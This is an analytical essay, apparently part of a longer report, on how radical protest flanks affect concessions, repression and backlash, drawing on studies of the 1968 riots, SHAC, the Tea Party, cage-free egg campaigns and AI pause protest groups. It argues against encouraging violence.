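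### Where the predictions differ

Preemption and the explanations that need no threat make different predictions about when moderates should gain.

| | Preemption | Contrast | Attention | Shift in demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Does harm to the target matter?** | Yes, a greater expected loss justifies a larger concession | No, the radicals only have to look more extreme | Only if it attracts coverage | No, people only have to hear the demand |
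| **Must the public be watching?** | No, a private threat can be enough | Yes, or donors or officials must compare the groups | Yes | Yes, or at least the people who shape policy debates |
| **Must moderates be able to restrain radicals?** | Yes, or reduce the risk of escalation in some other way | No, but it helps if people can tell them apart | No | No |

The evidence on public support favours the contrast explanation, although the effect is small and inconsistent. Participants in the experiments were not the radicals' targets, and nothing they read suggested that the moderates could restrain the radicals. Some may have supported the moderates as a safer alternative to people they feared, but the experiments did not measure this. Attention is the natural explanation for the effect on news coverage, and the Just Stop Oil figures support it.

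For concessions by companies, the evidence leans towards preemption, because offers in the online bargaining experiment rose with the threatened harm.

The most useful evidence on government concessions is the finding that fringe terrorism helped only centrally led campaigns. This fits preemption, but contrast could explain part of it, because a campaign with recognised leaders is also easier to tell apart from the attackers.

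Contrast and preemption can also work together. Suppose a government expects a loss of 10 from escalation and could prevent it by making a concession. If conceding would bring a loss of 15, mostly because the government's own supporters distrust the movement, it will refuse. If the radicals make the moderates look respectable enough to reduce that loss to 8, the government will concede. The threat was too small to produce the concession by itself, but without it the government would have had no reason to accept even a loss of 8.

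## When does a threat bring repression or backlash instead?

Radicals can also make it more damaging for a government to concede to moderates. Take the government that would give up 8 to prevent a loss of 10. A more frightening radical flank might double the threatened loss to 20. But if the government's own supporters came to associate the moderates with people they feared, it might lose 25 by conceding, and so would refuse.

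A credible threat can hurt moderates in three ways. The target may expect to lose less by repressing the movement than by making any concession. The public may turn against the cause, so that officials lose votes by helping anyone connected with it. Or the target may treat moderates and radicals as one group, so that moderates have no separate deal to offer. These effects can reinforce one another, since a crackdown does a government less political damage when the public already dislikes the movement.

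### Violent protest and the 1968 election

In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) studied how black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972 affected news coverage and voting. A "violent" protest here is one in which protesters began the violence, not a peaceful march that the police attacked.

A county counted as exposed if, in the two years before an election, a protest had taken place within 100 miles, close enough for local news to cover it. Wasow compared changes in the same counties' votes across the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972, allowing for income, education, population and other characteristics. Wasow measured the Democratic share of the vote because the Democrats had become the party more favourable to civil rights. In counties at least 90% white, that share was about 1.6 percentage points higher after nonviolent protest. After violent protest, it was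 between 2.2 and 5.4 points lower, depending on the model.

Riots do not break out at random, so Wasow also used rainfall to estimate their effect. After the assassination of Martin Luther King on 4 April 1968, there were 137 violent protests. Fewer people gather outdoors when it rains, so rain that week made some counties less likely to be near a riot for reasons unrelated to politics. Using only the differences in exposure that rainfall predicted, Wasow estimated that the riots cut the Democratic vote share by 5.6 to 7.9 percentage points in counties that were at least 90% white. The November vote had no clear relationship with rain earlier in April, before the assassination, or later in the month, when most of the unrest was over.

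Simpler comparisons of the same counties gave a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points. The rainfall method deals better with hidden differences between counties, but neighbouring counties share the same weather, so it has fewer independent observations than there are counties. The direction of the effect seems more certain than its size.

Even a small shift could have mattered in 1968, when Richard Nixon narrowly beat the Democrat, Hubert Humphrey. Wasow simulated the election 10,000 times without the April riots, adding about two points to Humphrey's vote share in the affected counties. Humphrey won about 75% of the simulations, most often with 275 electoral votes, five more than he needed. Wasow varied the size of the effect only slightly and assumed that all of Humphrey's gains came from Nixon, so the result is less certain than the 75% figure implies.

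Wasow's explanation is that protesters' tactics shaped what newspapers wrote about. In a sample of 3,213 articles about 500 protests, Wasow compared those that used the word "store". When protesters were nonviolent, 46% of these articles were about a boycott, sit-in or lunch counter. When protesters were violent, 77% of them mentioned a riot. When police used violence against peaceful protesters, the coverage was still mostly about rights. When protesters were violent, the *New York Times* ran longer and more prominent articles, but these were more likely to be about disorder. Wasow had no county-level data on news coverage, so the link from these articles to the votes is plausible but untested.

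Congress responded with both concession and repression. A week after King's death, it passed the Civil Rights Act of 1968, which banned discrimination in housing but also included an anti-riot measure that conservatives had supported. Wasow suggests that violent and nonviolent protest can both win benefits, but that violence carries a much greater risk of lasting punitive laws. This is consistent with Fording's finding that welfare and imprisonment both grew after riots.

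Wasow compared types of protest, not moderate groups with and without a radical flank, so these estimates do not measure a radical flank effect. But they suggest why fear of riots may not produce concessions in a democracy. An official who fears more riots may also fear losing the next election to an opponent who promises to suppress them.

The result may not apply to smaller outbreaks or other periods. Wasow, whose data include more than 750 violent protests, accepts that fewer might have had a different effect or none. In an article by Daniela Blei, the political scientist Ryan Enos warns that racial politics have changed greatly since the 1960s and that the destruction then was far greater than in recent riots. History News Network pointed out that Joe Biden kept rising in the polls after the 2020 unrest in Minneapolis, although many commentators had expected a repeat of 1968. But few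 critics dispute what happened in 1968 itself. A long critique of Wasow in Current Affairs (2020) accepts the finding.

### Winning publicity and losing support

Protesters can provoke a backlash without violence. *The activist's dilemma*, by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, defined extreme protest as action that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, a definition that includes blocking a road. Its six experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Psyciencia. Participants read about moderate or extreme protests for causes that included animal rights, gun control and opposition to abortion.

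Extreme action reduced support for the movement in all six experiments that Feinberg reports in *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020). Sympathisers reacted much as others did. Conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals became less supportive of protesters who blocked traffic to a Donald Trump rally. Extreme protests against Trump even made people more willing to support him. Participants tended to see extreme actions as immoral, felt less emotional connection with the protesters, and then identified less with the movement.

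Extreme tactics that reduce public support can also attract publicity and put pressure on institutions. The evidence for publicity and pressure comes from earlier research, since the experiments tested only support. Activists may not recognise this trade-off. In a pilot study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, 114 of 121 activists were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, and they expected these to increase public support.

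One objection is that the experiments gave moderate and extreme protests the same audience. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, points out that extreme protests usually get far more coverage. Suppose a march slightly improves the opinions of 1,000 people who hear about it, and a roadblock improves opinion by half as much among 20,000. The roadblock's total effect is ten times as large. But if the roadblock slightly worsens each person's opinion, the extra coverage increases the total harm. The objection therefore works only if extreme protest is better than no protest, which a comparison with moderate protest can't establish.

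Some backlash also fades. Ostarek, Klein and colleagues (2025) studied the group Animal Rising's disruption of the Grand National, a British horse race. Immediately afterwards, people who were more aware of the protest had more negative attitudes towards animals, but six months later that link had disappeared. The protest also brought the group a sharp rise in media attention and new supporters. A movement that can wait may recover from such backlash, but a minister who must decide within weeks will face it at its strongest.

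These findings are compatible with the small gains for moderate groups that Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found. Someone may prefer the moderates to the radicals and still care less about the cause than before. A moderate group that wants donations may still benefit, but one that wants a new law is probably worse off, because legislators will care more about support for the law than about the group's popularity.

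### The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences

A threat can succeed against one target and fail against another in the same campaign. Activists launched Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) in Britain in 1999 to close down Huntingdon Life Sciences, then the world's largest contractor for animal testing. In *Deepening the Explanation of Radical Flank Effects* (2018), the sociologist Rune Ellefsen used the campaign to trace how radicals' effects vary. SHAC's moderates and radicals both wanted the company to close and differed only in their methods. The moderates organised openly and mostly within the law, while an underground wing used intimidation and sabotage.

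*The Dynamics of Restraint in the Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty Campaign* (Ellefsen and Busher, 2020) reports that more than 250 companies cut their links with Huntingdon under pressure over the whole campaign. Huntingdon was close to collapse by early 2001. Many of the companies gave ethical reasons for leaving. But according to Faunalytics' *Exploring Animal Advocacy And The 'Radical Flank Effect'*, Huntingdon executives told Ellefsen that their partners had mainly feared retaliation from the radicals. The executives had a reason to prefer that explanation, since the alternative was that their partners disapproved of their work. But the campaign's open organisers also thought that the radicals had driven businesses away by making the movement seem more dangerous than it was.

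A supplier could usually drop one customer at little cost, which made it close to what Luders calls an accommodator. Huntingdon could satisfy the campaign only by shutting down, so it had no reason to concede. Fear of the radicals led suppliers to give the open campaign what it asked for, but they were not placating moderates with a smaller concession, since both wings wanted them to drop Huntingdon.

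The campaign's success against Huntingdon's suppliers helped to bring in a far stronger opponent, the government. Each supplier that left gave up only a little business, but together their departures threatened an industry that ministers wanted to keep. In July 2001, when Huntingdon was reportedly hours from bankruptcy, the government changed regulations so that the Bank of England could rescue it. Over the next few years, under pressure from industry, the government gave police and prosecutors much wider powers.

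Repression of SHAC backfired at first. Ellefsen (2021), in *The Unintended Consequences of Escalated Repression*, finds that it made things worse for the protesters' targets, radicalised some activists and discouraged lawful protest. A crackdown can therefore raise the risk of escalation before it lowers it. In May 2007, 700 police officers raided 32 addresses in Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium and arrested SHAC's founders and 27 other people. Long prison sentences followed. Both lawful and unlawful protest declined, some businesses returned to Huntingdon, and SHAC closed in 2014. Ellefsen (2016), in *Judicial opportunities and the death of SHAC*, attributes the campaign's decline largely to changes in the law and criminal justice.

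The open organisers bore much of this repression. They were easier to find than the underground activists and had mostly declined to denounce them, though SHAC did condemn assaults on two Huntingdon executives in 2001. Evidence at the trials showed that some organisers had taken part in both wings' activities, so the authorities were not always confusing moderates with radicals. But most of the protest was lawful. Police counted about 1,200 incidents connected with animal research in 2006, most of them related to SHAC, and a quarter were crimes.

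The public did not distinguish carefully between the two wings either. Faunalytics reports that approval of SHAC fell as violence by its supporters rose, which let the government act with little opposition. Groups outside the campaign also hurt SHAC's reputation. In 2004 one of them pressured a farm that bred guinea pigs for laboratories, using a method so widely condemned that the anger spread to SHAC. The owners eventually agreed to stop breeding the animals, as the people who threatened them had wanted, but the rest of the movement shared the blame.

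A researcher would have measured a strong positive radical flank effect using data that ended in early 2001, but a negative one using data that began in 2007. The effect also depended on the target, since the radicals were making the state more hostile even while they were driving suppliers away.

### What separates concession from repression

Governments normally respond to dissent first with repression, as Belgioioso and colleagues note. Whether they then turn to concessions depends partly on how easily they can isolate the radicals. Precise policing takes time and good information, and indiscriminate repression can increase support for the radicals or alienate the security forces. A concession to moderates is therefore attractive when a government can't find the radicals but could win over their potential recruits, though it doesn't need to concede if the police can arrest only the radicals.

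SHAC's structure made it vulnerable to repression. Its underground wing was hard to find but relied on the open organisation to do research and choose targets. Arresting people in the open organisation therefore weakened the underground wing too. A moderate organisation that radicals depend on has more influence over them, but it is also a more useful target for the police.

Moderates can make a concession more likely by denouncing the radicals and by restraining them. Denunciation helps a government explain to its own supporters why it is dealing with the moderates, while restraint gives it something in return for a concession. In Albany, Georgia, in July 1962, some protesters threw rocks and bottles at police who had orders to hold back. King and other leaders called off further protests and declared a "day of penance". They had clearly denounced the violence and restrained it fairly effectively,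 but the city commission still refused to desegregate. The commission could wait because its police had avoided the brutality that might have won the protesters sympathy.

Moderates who denounce radicals may gain better protection from the state but lose allies and some of their leverage over companies. SHAC's moderates told Ellefsen that they knew the risks of associating with the radicals but wanted to show solidarity under repression. Their unity with the radicals also kept businesses afraid.

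Public opinion affects how much support a government loses by conceding or by repressing. In a polarised society, a government's supporters may treat any reform as a surrender, as many unionists did in Northern Ireland. The same government may lose little by repressing people who would never have voted for it. Where many voters are undecided, a government risks losing more support by looking brutal, but protesters also risk losing more by frightening people. In Wasow's simulation, Humphrey's gains came from states in the Midwest and Mid-Atlantic where white moderates could have voted either way. Extreme protests also put off sympathisers in Feinberg's experiments, so protesters may lose support from their own side even in a polarised society.

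The target's coercive power may matter most. A company can sue, hire guards or ignore a campaign, but it can't arrest anyone. So conceding is more often its best option, unless it can persuade the state to act for it. A government with effective police and a secure majority can refuse more easily.

Even a powerful government can lose by using force against peaceful protesters. Civil rights leaders chose Birmingham and Selma for protests partly because they expected the local police to react violently in front of reporters. The police did, and their violence helped the movement. Wasow's analysis of newspaper coverage suggests that protesters lose much of this advantage when they use violence themselves, because newspapers then cover even brutal policing as part of a story about disorder.

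### Should moderates welcome a violent flank?

Even if threats sometimes produce concessions, moderates have a moral reason not to welcome or quietly encourage violence by others, because it injures and terrorises people to improve someone else's bargaining position. Many of those people, such as a supplier's employees or an executive's family, have no power to grant what the movement wants. People who do have that power, such as the head of a laboratory or an AI company, aren't legitimate targets either. A group that encourages attacks shares responsibility for them, including for injuries and deaths it did not intend.

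Hall (2012), writing about the US prosecution of SHAC campaigners, insists on distinguishing intimidation from respect for the environment and living things. Violence can make people forget this distinction, even if they object only to the intimidation.

Someone who believes a catastrophe is coming may reply that a smaller wrong is justified if it prevents a much larger one. That argument needs strong evidence that violence would prevent the catastrophe and that nothing less harmful would. No study of radical flanks comes close to providing that evidence.

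The finding that fringe terrorism was followed by gains for centrally led campaigns is the one most favourable to a violent flank, but it does not support encouraging one. Belgioioso and colleagues found no case in their data in which a mainstream nonviolent organisation had organised the terrorism or colluded with the groups responsible. The gains went to moderates who could offer a government a way to avoid violence. A government that learned those moderates had helped to cause the violence would have less reason to trust their promises and a good reason to arrest them.

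Encouraging violence would also put at risk the participation that peaceful campaigns depend on. Chenoweth and Schock found that campaigns with violent flanks tend to have fewer active participants. People who would join a lawful march may stay home if they expect violence or prosecution, and the first to leave are likely to be the cautious people who make a movement look respectable. Belgioioso and colleagues warn that moderates can lose legitimacy just by failing to condemn attacks.

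Moderates also can't rely on a violent fringe to stay small. In Sri Lanka, Tamil moderates lost control of their movement to the militants. Research that Wasow cites found that mainly violent campaigns succeeded about 26% of the time and nonviolent ones about 53%. Those figures compare whole campaigns, so they don't measure the effect of a fringe, but they are a reason to worry that a movement is less likely to succeed if its violent fringe takes over.

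Moderates can argue that reform would reduce support for violence without encouraging or excusing it. They can condemn an attack, cooperate with the police and still press for the changes they wanted before it happened. A government is more likely to listen if it believes they would have tried to stop the attack.

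## Can a small, peaceful protest pose a credible threat?

Escalation can be nonviolent. In April 1963, a group of clergymen called the civil rights demonstrations in Birmingham, Alabama, "unwise and untimely" and urged negotiation instead. Martin Luther King (1963) replied in *Letter from Birmingham Jail* that he wanted negotiation too, and that nonviolent direct action aims to produce a crisis serious enough to "inevitably open the door to negotiation".

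Black leaders in Birmingham had already tried negotiating without that pressure. In September 1962, the city's merchants made several promises, including to remove the humiliating racial signs from their stores, and the local movement agreed to stop demonstrating. The merchants briefly took down a few signs and left the rest up. Acemoglu and Robinson's franchise model predicts this kind of broken promise, because the merchants had little reason to keep their promises once the demonstrations stopped.

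The organisers planned their next protests for Easter, the busiest shopping season after Christmas, when a boycott would hurt the merchants most. This put pressure even on people who still supported segregation, such as Sidney Smyer.

King's second warning is closer to a radical flank effect. He said he stood between black people who had adjusted to segregation and black nationalists who had lost faith in America. He predicted that millions of black Americans would turn to the nationalists if white people dismissed the nonviolent campaigners as agitators. He added that people who could not release their frustrations through nonviolent protest would turn to violence, which he called "not a threat but a fact of history". A white leader who believed him had a reason to settle besides protecting Easter sales.

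The organisers could start and end the boycott themselves, so they could promise the merchants an end to it. They could make a turn to black nationalism less likely by showing that nonviolence worked, but they could not promise to prevent one.

King was arguing a case, so his letter is not independent evidence that the pressure worked as he described. A boycott also needs many shoppers to join. Most protests calling for a pause in AI development have involved a few dozen or a few hundred people, and a protest of that size usually does its target very little harm on the day. It can still matter if the target sees it as a sign of something larger.

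### What turnout tells an official

An official watching a march wants to know how many of the people who stayed home agree with the marchers. In *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, Lohmann (1993) works out when the official can infer this from turnout.

1. People have private information about how good or bad the current policy is. The political leader lacks this information and would change the policy if enough people had reason to be unhappy with it.
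2. Taking part in a protest costs time and effort, so people do it only if they care enough about the outcome.
3. Some people have such strong preferences that they will protest whatever their own information suggests, because they want to sway the leader. Lohmann calls them extremists.
4. Other people are nearly indifferent between the policies. They stay at home even if they know something useful.
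5. In between are activist moderates, who protest only if their own information gives them a strong enough reason. Their turnout is the only part that tells the leader anything new.
6. The leader therefore subtracts the extremists who would have come anyway, and changes the policy if the estimated number of activist moderates is above a critical threshold.

"Extremist" here refers to how fixed someone's preference is, not to tactics. A person who attends every peaceful vigil counts as one.

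Suppose a legislator knows that a group has 200 committed activists who come to every march. The legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that discontent is widespread. If it is, there is a 60% chance that at least 50 other people will join the march. If it isn't, the chance is only 5%.

If at least 50 newcomers join the 200 activists on the march, the legislator should put the chance of widespread discontent at 75%. If fewer join, the estimate should fall to about 10%, because widespread discontent would probably have brought more people out. Marching would then make the group look weaker than staying at home would have.

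Suppose widespread discontent would do the legislator 40 units of harm, and a concession would prevent it but do 15 units of harm itself. Before the march, the expected loss from not conceding was 8, so conceding was not worthwhile. After a march with 50 newcomers, it is 30, so conceding is worthwhile. After a march by the activists alone, it is about 4.

Who attends a protest can matter more than how many attend. Fifty of a company's engineers outside its office, or fifty lifelong supporters of a legislator's party, would be more surprising than another fifty members of the protest group. People who stay away also provide information. In *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures*, Lohmann (1995) considers people who can act for the status quo, act against it or abstain, and a policymaker who learns from both the actions and the abstentions.

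A radical flank is at a disadvantage in this model because officials are most likely to discount its members. Officials learn something from a march by radicals when it draws people nobody expected to join.

### What the Tea Party rallies changed

It is hard to measure whether protests change policy, because large protests tend to happen where opinion is already shifting. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used rainfall to address this problem, as Wasow did for the riots of April 1968. They studied the Tea Party, a conservative movement that opposed the Obama administration's economic policies. On 15 April 2009, between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part in more than 500 Tea Party rallies across the United States.

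Rain cut local attendance roughly in half. The researchers compared places with similar populations, voting histories and usual chances of rain in April. The rainy and dry places had voted alike in 2008, so any later difference between them was probably due to the rallies.

| Later outcome | Difference where the rally day was dry |
|---|---|
| Local Tea Party organisers, 2010 | About 13% more |
| Attendance at the next year's rallies | Roughly double |
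| Strong support for the Tea Party, October 2010 | About 6 percentage points higher, against an average of 12% |
| Republican share of the 2010 vote for the House of Representatives | About 1.6 percentage points higher |
| Voting by sitting members of the House, 2010 | About one more conservative vote out of 24 |
| Chance that a Democratic member retired | About 9 percentage points higher |

In the basic estimate, each additional protester led to about 12 additional Republican votes, with a margin of error from about 4 to 21. Madestam and colleagues also estimate a national total of 3.2 to 5.8 million votes, which is only about seven per protester. Both figures assume that rain affected votes only by reducing attendance. But a wet rally may also be less inspiring and attract fewer reporters, and local newspapers did publish less about the Tea Party where it had rained.

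Members of Congress from the dry districts already had more conservative voting records in 2009, the year before the midterm election. That fits a response to the threat of losing votes, although some members may have changed their minds along with their constituents. Either way, the study does not show a radical flank effect, because it did not compare moderate groups with and without radicals beside them.

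Madestam and colleagues doubt that Lohmann's model can fully explain these results. Rain on one day has nothing to do with what local people believe, so a legislator should not conclude that they are content because rain kept a rally small. A legislator who forgot to allow for the weather would learn what they believe from polls, letters and later events, and the effect should fade. Instead, the estimated effect on House votes was slightly larger in 2010 than in 2009.

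Their explanation is that the rallies created support as well as revealing it. People who had never met became organisers together, held regular meetings and persuaded their neighbours. If so, an official who ignores a protest because few people agree with it may be making a mistake, since the protest can change how many people agree a year later.

Average attendance was about 815 in counties that had a rally, which is not small by the standards of most pressure groups. But the differences in the table came from modest changes in attendance, which rain reduced by an average of about 230 people in these counties. The Tea Party also had a national network and sympathetic candidates to vote for. A group without these may recruit just as well at a rally but have no way to turn its recruits into votes.

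### What investors do when protesters appear

Companies don't face voters, but most large ones have shareholders. Brayden King (2011) summarises that scholars usually explain activists' influence over organisations by their ability to disrupt resources and routines. In 2007, he and Sarah Soule tested whether protests also affect share prices. They collected 342 protests against US companies that the *New York Times* reported between 1962 and 1990, and compared each company's share price with the price expected from its past relationship to the wider market.

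From 20 trading days before a protest to five days after it, the target's shares returned about 1 percentage point less than expected. When King and Soule left out 68 protests that coincided with other company news, such as earnings announcements or lawsuits, the average shortfall was 0.4 points. Over the two days ending on the day of the protest, it was about 0.3 points. Two of the three estimates that exclude those 68 protests narrowly miss the usual standard for statistical significance.

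A fall of 0.3% to 1% would take $30 million to $100 million off the value of a $10 billion company, a striking amount for protests that drew about 90 people on average. But shareholders would recover this paper loss if the price recovered, and the study did not follow prices for long enough to find out whether it did. The longest period it measured also starts well before the protest, so some of the fall may reflect trouble at the company that helped prompt the protest.

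Returns were about 4 points lower for protests about the treatment of workers, and about 5.5 points lower for protests about consumer issues, than for protests about other issues. Both estimates have wide margins of error. Investors may have worried more when the complaint involved people the company relied on to make or buy its products.

Each additional paragraph of coverage in the *New York Times* was associated with a further fall of 0.1 points, or about 1.2 points more for a 20-paragraph article than for the typical article of eight paragraphs. Companies that had received more coverage in the previous year lost less, perhaps because investors already knew their faults.

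The size of the protest had no clear effect, nor did the number of organisations behind it or the presence of a boycott. King told BYU, where he then taught, that the best weapon for people with little power was extensive media coverage. The result for size is uncertain because the data include so few large protests. The best estimate was a fall of 1.5 points for every additional 1,000 protesters, but the true effect could be twice that or zero. The study also includes only protests that reached a national newspaper, which excludes most small protests.

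### The campaigns against caged hens

Corporate campaigns for hens are probably the best evidence that small groups can be powerful. A few staff and volunteers can run one against a well-known company. They demand that the company stop buying eggs from caged hens by a stated date, which is easy to understand and check. Meeting the demand is also cheap for a business that mainly sells hotel rooms or biscuits, since eggs are a small part of its costs.

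Suppose a restaurant chain has sales of $1 billion a year and makes 25 cents of profit on each additional dollar of sales. Switching to cage-free eggs would cost it an extra $500,000 a year. A campaign that drove away one customer in 500 would cost it the same amount. These figures are invented, but they show why managers could agree to switch without expecting a mass boycott.

Campaigners can also approach a company's rivals one by one. Each company that agrees makes it harder for the next to say the change is impossible. The Humane League, an animal welfare organisation, publishes a "Hall of Fame" of food manufacturers that includes Hershey and Campbell's, and a "Hall of Shame" that includes Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods, which removed their pledges (Ohlemeier, 2026, *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*).

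By May 2024, food companies had made nearly 2,600 cage-free pledges and 1,199 companies had completed the change, according to The Baja Post's *New Data Shows 89% of Cage-Free Egg Commitments Are Fulfilled* (2024). The figures come from the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of 95 animal protection groups. The alliance's next report found that companies had kept 92% of the pledges due by 2024, according to Sarfas's summary, *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*. Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* reports that it covered 1,147 companies. In the United States, the share of laying hens in cage-free housing has risen from 10% to 48% in a decade, according to BriefGlance's *Cage-Free Divide* (2026).

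The 92% figure probably overstates how well companies have kept their pledges. It counts every pledge equally, no matter how many eggs the company buys. It also leaves out pledges due in 2025, which several large companies have missed. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* reports that the supermarket chain Kroger was one of them. Mukha (2026) found in *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* that most businesses in China that promised to use only cage-free eggs by 2025 have not done so.

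LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release from November, names ten multinationals that had promised to go cage-free worldwide by 2025 but had not confirmed doing so in Asia. The companies' own figures show uneven progress.

| Company | What it measures | North America or Europe | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| IHG | Hotels meeting the pledge, 2025 | 99% (US) | 0% (Greater China) |
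| Marriott | Egg spending that is cage-free at hotels it manages, 2025 | 91% (US) | 59% (Greater China) |
| Unilever | Eggs that are cage-free | 100% (both) | 7% (Asia and Oceania, 2023) |

The Open Wing Alliance praised Unilever in the report that gave the 92% figure, but Unilever has since said it will end its commitment to reach 100% worldwide. Sodexo, a catering company, has set deadlines as late as 2035 in some countries.

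A company spends almost nothing when it makes a pledge, and the pledge ends the campaign. The expense comes years later, when the campaigners may have moved on. If a company signed only to avoid a fight, we would expect it to keep the promise where someone is still watching and let it lapse elsewhere, which is roughly what happened. But cage-free eggs are also scarcer and more expensive in much of Asia, so even a company that sincerely agreed with the campaigners might be late in keeping its pledge there.

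Laws have helped as well. Eleven US states now ban the production or sale of eggs from caged hens, so companies there would have had to change even without a campaign. *Hotels, Eggs, and the Corporate Capture of Animal Advocacy* (HERBIVORE CLUB, 2026) cites a report on the hotel industry that attributes progress more to regulation, cost and supply than to demand from guests. The pledge figures therefore don't show how much the campaigns achieved on their own.

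HERBIVORE CLUB opposes using hens for eggs at all, and calls the corporate pledges "theatre". The groups that won the pledges are moderate by comparison, but they made the threats themselves, and there is no sign that companies signed because they feared anyone more radical. The hen campaigns are evidence that a small group can pose a credible threat, but not that its threat would help a different group.

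### When a few people can impose a large cost

A small group can do the most harm when its target has something valuable that a little pressure can damage. Birmingham's merchants had Easter sales, and a food company has its brand. For a dam developer, it may be a state certificate it needs, and for a politician, it may be a narrow majority. If the Tea Party estimate of 12 votes per protester held for another movement, 50 additional protesters would mean about 600 votes. That could unseat a politician who won by 500 votes but would hardly threaten one who won by 50,000.

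The damage a protest must threaten depends on how much the concession would cost. The restaurant chain in the earlier example should agree to a $500,000 change if it would otherwise lose one customer in 500. If the change would cost $50 million, perhaps because the chain would have to close a profitable part of its business, the campaign would have to drive away one customer in five. Few small groups can do that. A small group with an expensive demand may therefore do better to ask first for a cheaper part of it, which is often what moderates already want.

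The group must also be able to keep up the pressure. A company can wait out a single protest, and it can let a promise lapse if nobody checks. Animal welfare groups publish regular report cards on which companies have kept their pledges (Faunalytics, *Tactics In Practice*). In June 2026, The Humane League stepped up its campaign against Harris Teeter, a supermarket brand owned by Kroger, over delays in switching to cage-free eggs (*Kroger-Owned Premium Grocer, Harris Teeter, Faces National Pressure and Public Accountability Campaign*, 2026). This kind of pressure is cheap enough for a small staff to keep up for years. The group must also be willing to stop once the company keeps its promise.

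A group too small to do much harm can pose a credible threat only if the target believes it could grow. In February 1960, four students began a sit-in at the Woolworth's lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina. Similar protests soon spread across the South, and Luders recounts that a manager in Greensboro later reported that the protests had cost the store about $200,000. Merchants in other cities then had good reason to take even a handful of students seriously. Growth is most believable when a similar group has recently grown, when new kinds of people keep joining, or when larger organisations such as unions and churches might take up the cause.

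Frequent protest can weaken officials' belief that a movement might grow. A campaign against a brand may do new damage each time, but a march that does no damage works mainly as evidence of what may follow. If the same 200 people have marched every month for two years, an official can reasonably conclude that no one else will join.

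## What do AI pause protests cost, and whom?

Some people who work on AI safety use the preemption account to argue that their movement needs a radical wing. They reason that a government can ignore a movement that never upsets anyone, because the movement will be just as mild next year. But if a destructive fringe is recruiting from the same worried people, in their view, it gains members each time the government refuses the moderates, so the government has a reason to compromise with the moderates. People who hold this view don't necessarily want a pause, and they may want moderates to disown the fringe in public.

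Not every successful peaceful movement had such a fringe, although they sometimes claim this, citing Gandhi and King. Of the 57 successful nonviolent campaigns in Chenoweth and Schock's data, 35 had no armed group fighting at the same time.

The argument also fits pause protests badly. PauseAI, the best-known group that organises them, forbids its members to break the law. By this reasoning, a government can ignore a movement as mild as PauseAI unless its protests threaten some other kind of loss.

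### Why AI safety advocates disagree

Many defenders of protest expect a loud demand for a pause to widen the range of measures that moderates can propose without looking extreme, an argument that doesn't rely on threats. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, interviewed for Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, gives the example of Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The tactic was unpopular and the group said it had failed, but Rogers's organisation credits the campaign with making insulation a much more prominent issue, after which milder groups won policy changes. Because the roadblocks were disruptive, the example is weak evidence of what a lawful march can do.

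Critics think activism will damage the cause. The researcher Anton Leicht argues that a popular movement would risk associating reasonable organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters" and fill the policy debate with unworkable proposals. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* makes the related complaint that activists are drawn to dramatic stories about enemies because such stories attract attention.

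*Alistair's shortform* includes a discussion of whether to picket OpenAI. A blockade might make the company's engineers hostile to safety work or polarise the issue. Even if most people who considered a blockade decided against it for those reasons, the most optimistic few could go ahead. This is the "unilateralist's curse", in which a harmful action happens because many people can take it and only one has to misjudge it. Moderates have the same problem with any radical flank, since they can't veto what it does.

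Some activists also worry about polarisation. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that climate change had become a partisan issue in the United States and that AI safety must avoid the same outcome "at all costs".

The experiments described earlier don't settle the dispute, but they suggest that both sides overestimate the effects of a peaceful march. Extreme demands did little to help moderates unless they were combined with extreme tactics, and the clearest backlash followed action that people saw as disruptive or harmful.

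### Who is radical in what?

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023. The group wants a temporary worldwide pause on training the most powerful general AI systems, with an international agency to decide when development can safely resume. Its code of conduct prohibits violence and requires members to obey the law.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, PauseAI says they left the group because its leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) and anything more capable. Its members have blocked entrances to OpenAI's offices and chained doors shut, and police arrested three of them in February 2025. The group describes itself as nonviolent.

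Pull the Plug, a British group founded in late 2025, has milder aims. On its *About Us* page, the group says it is neither anti-tech nor anti-AI and asks the government to fund citizens' assemblies whose decisions on AI would be binding. In the United States, climate activists, civil rights leaders and labour unions launched Irreplaceable in August 2026 to campaign for a freeze on AI development and for federal regulation.

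| | **Conventional protest** | **Civil disobedience** |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants regulation or public oversight** | Pull the Plug | Extinction Rebellion, in its protests about AI |
| **Wants a pause, freeze or ban** | PauseAI, Irreplaceable | Stop AI |

The classification of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, is based partly on a protest in which two of its activists sprayed chalk on the windows of Meta's New York offices. The group also takes part in ordinary marches.

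ControlAI runs advertising campaigns and lobbies politicians but holds no demonstrations. It persuaded British MPs and peers to sign a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. It is an obvious candidate for a minister who wants someone respectable to deal with.

Stop AI is the clearest radical flank, but it has treated moderates as opponents. One of its protesters took the stage at a conference of effective altruists, a community that funds much AI safety work, and insulted the audience. Another shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who warns about the technology's dangers. Although moderates could easily show a company that they are separate from Stop AI, they would struggle to convince it that they could calm the group down.

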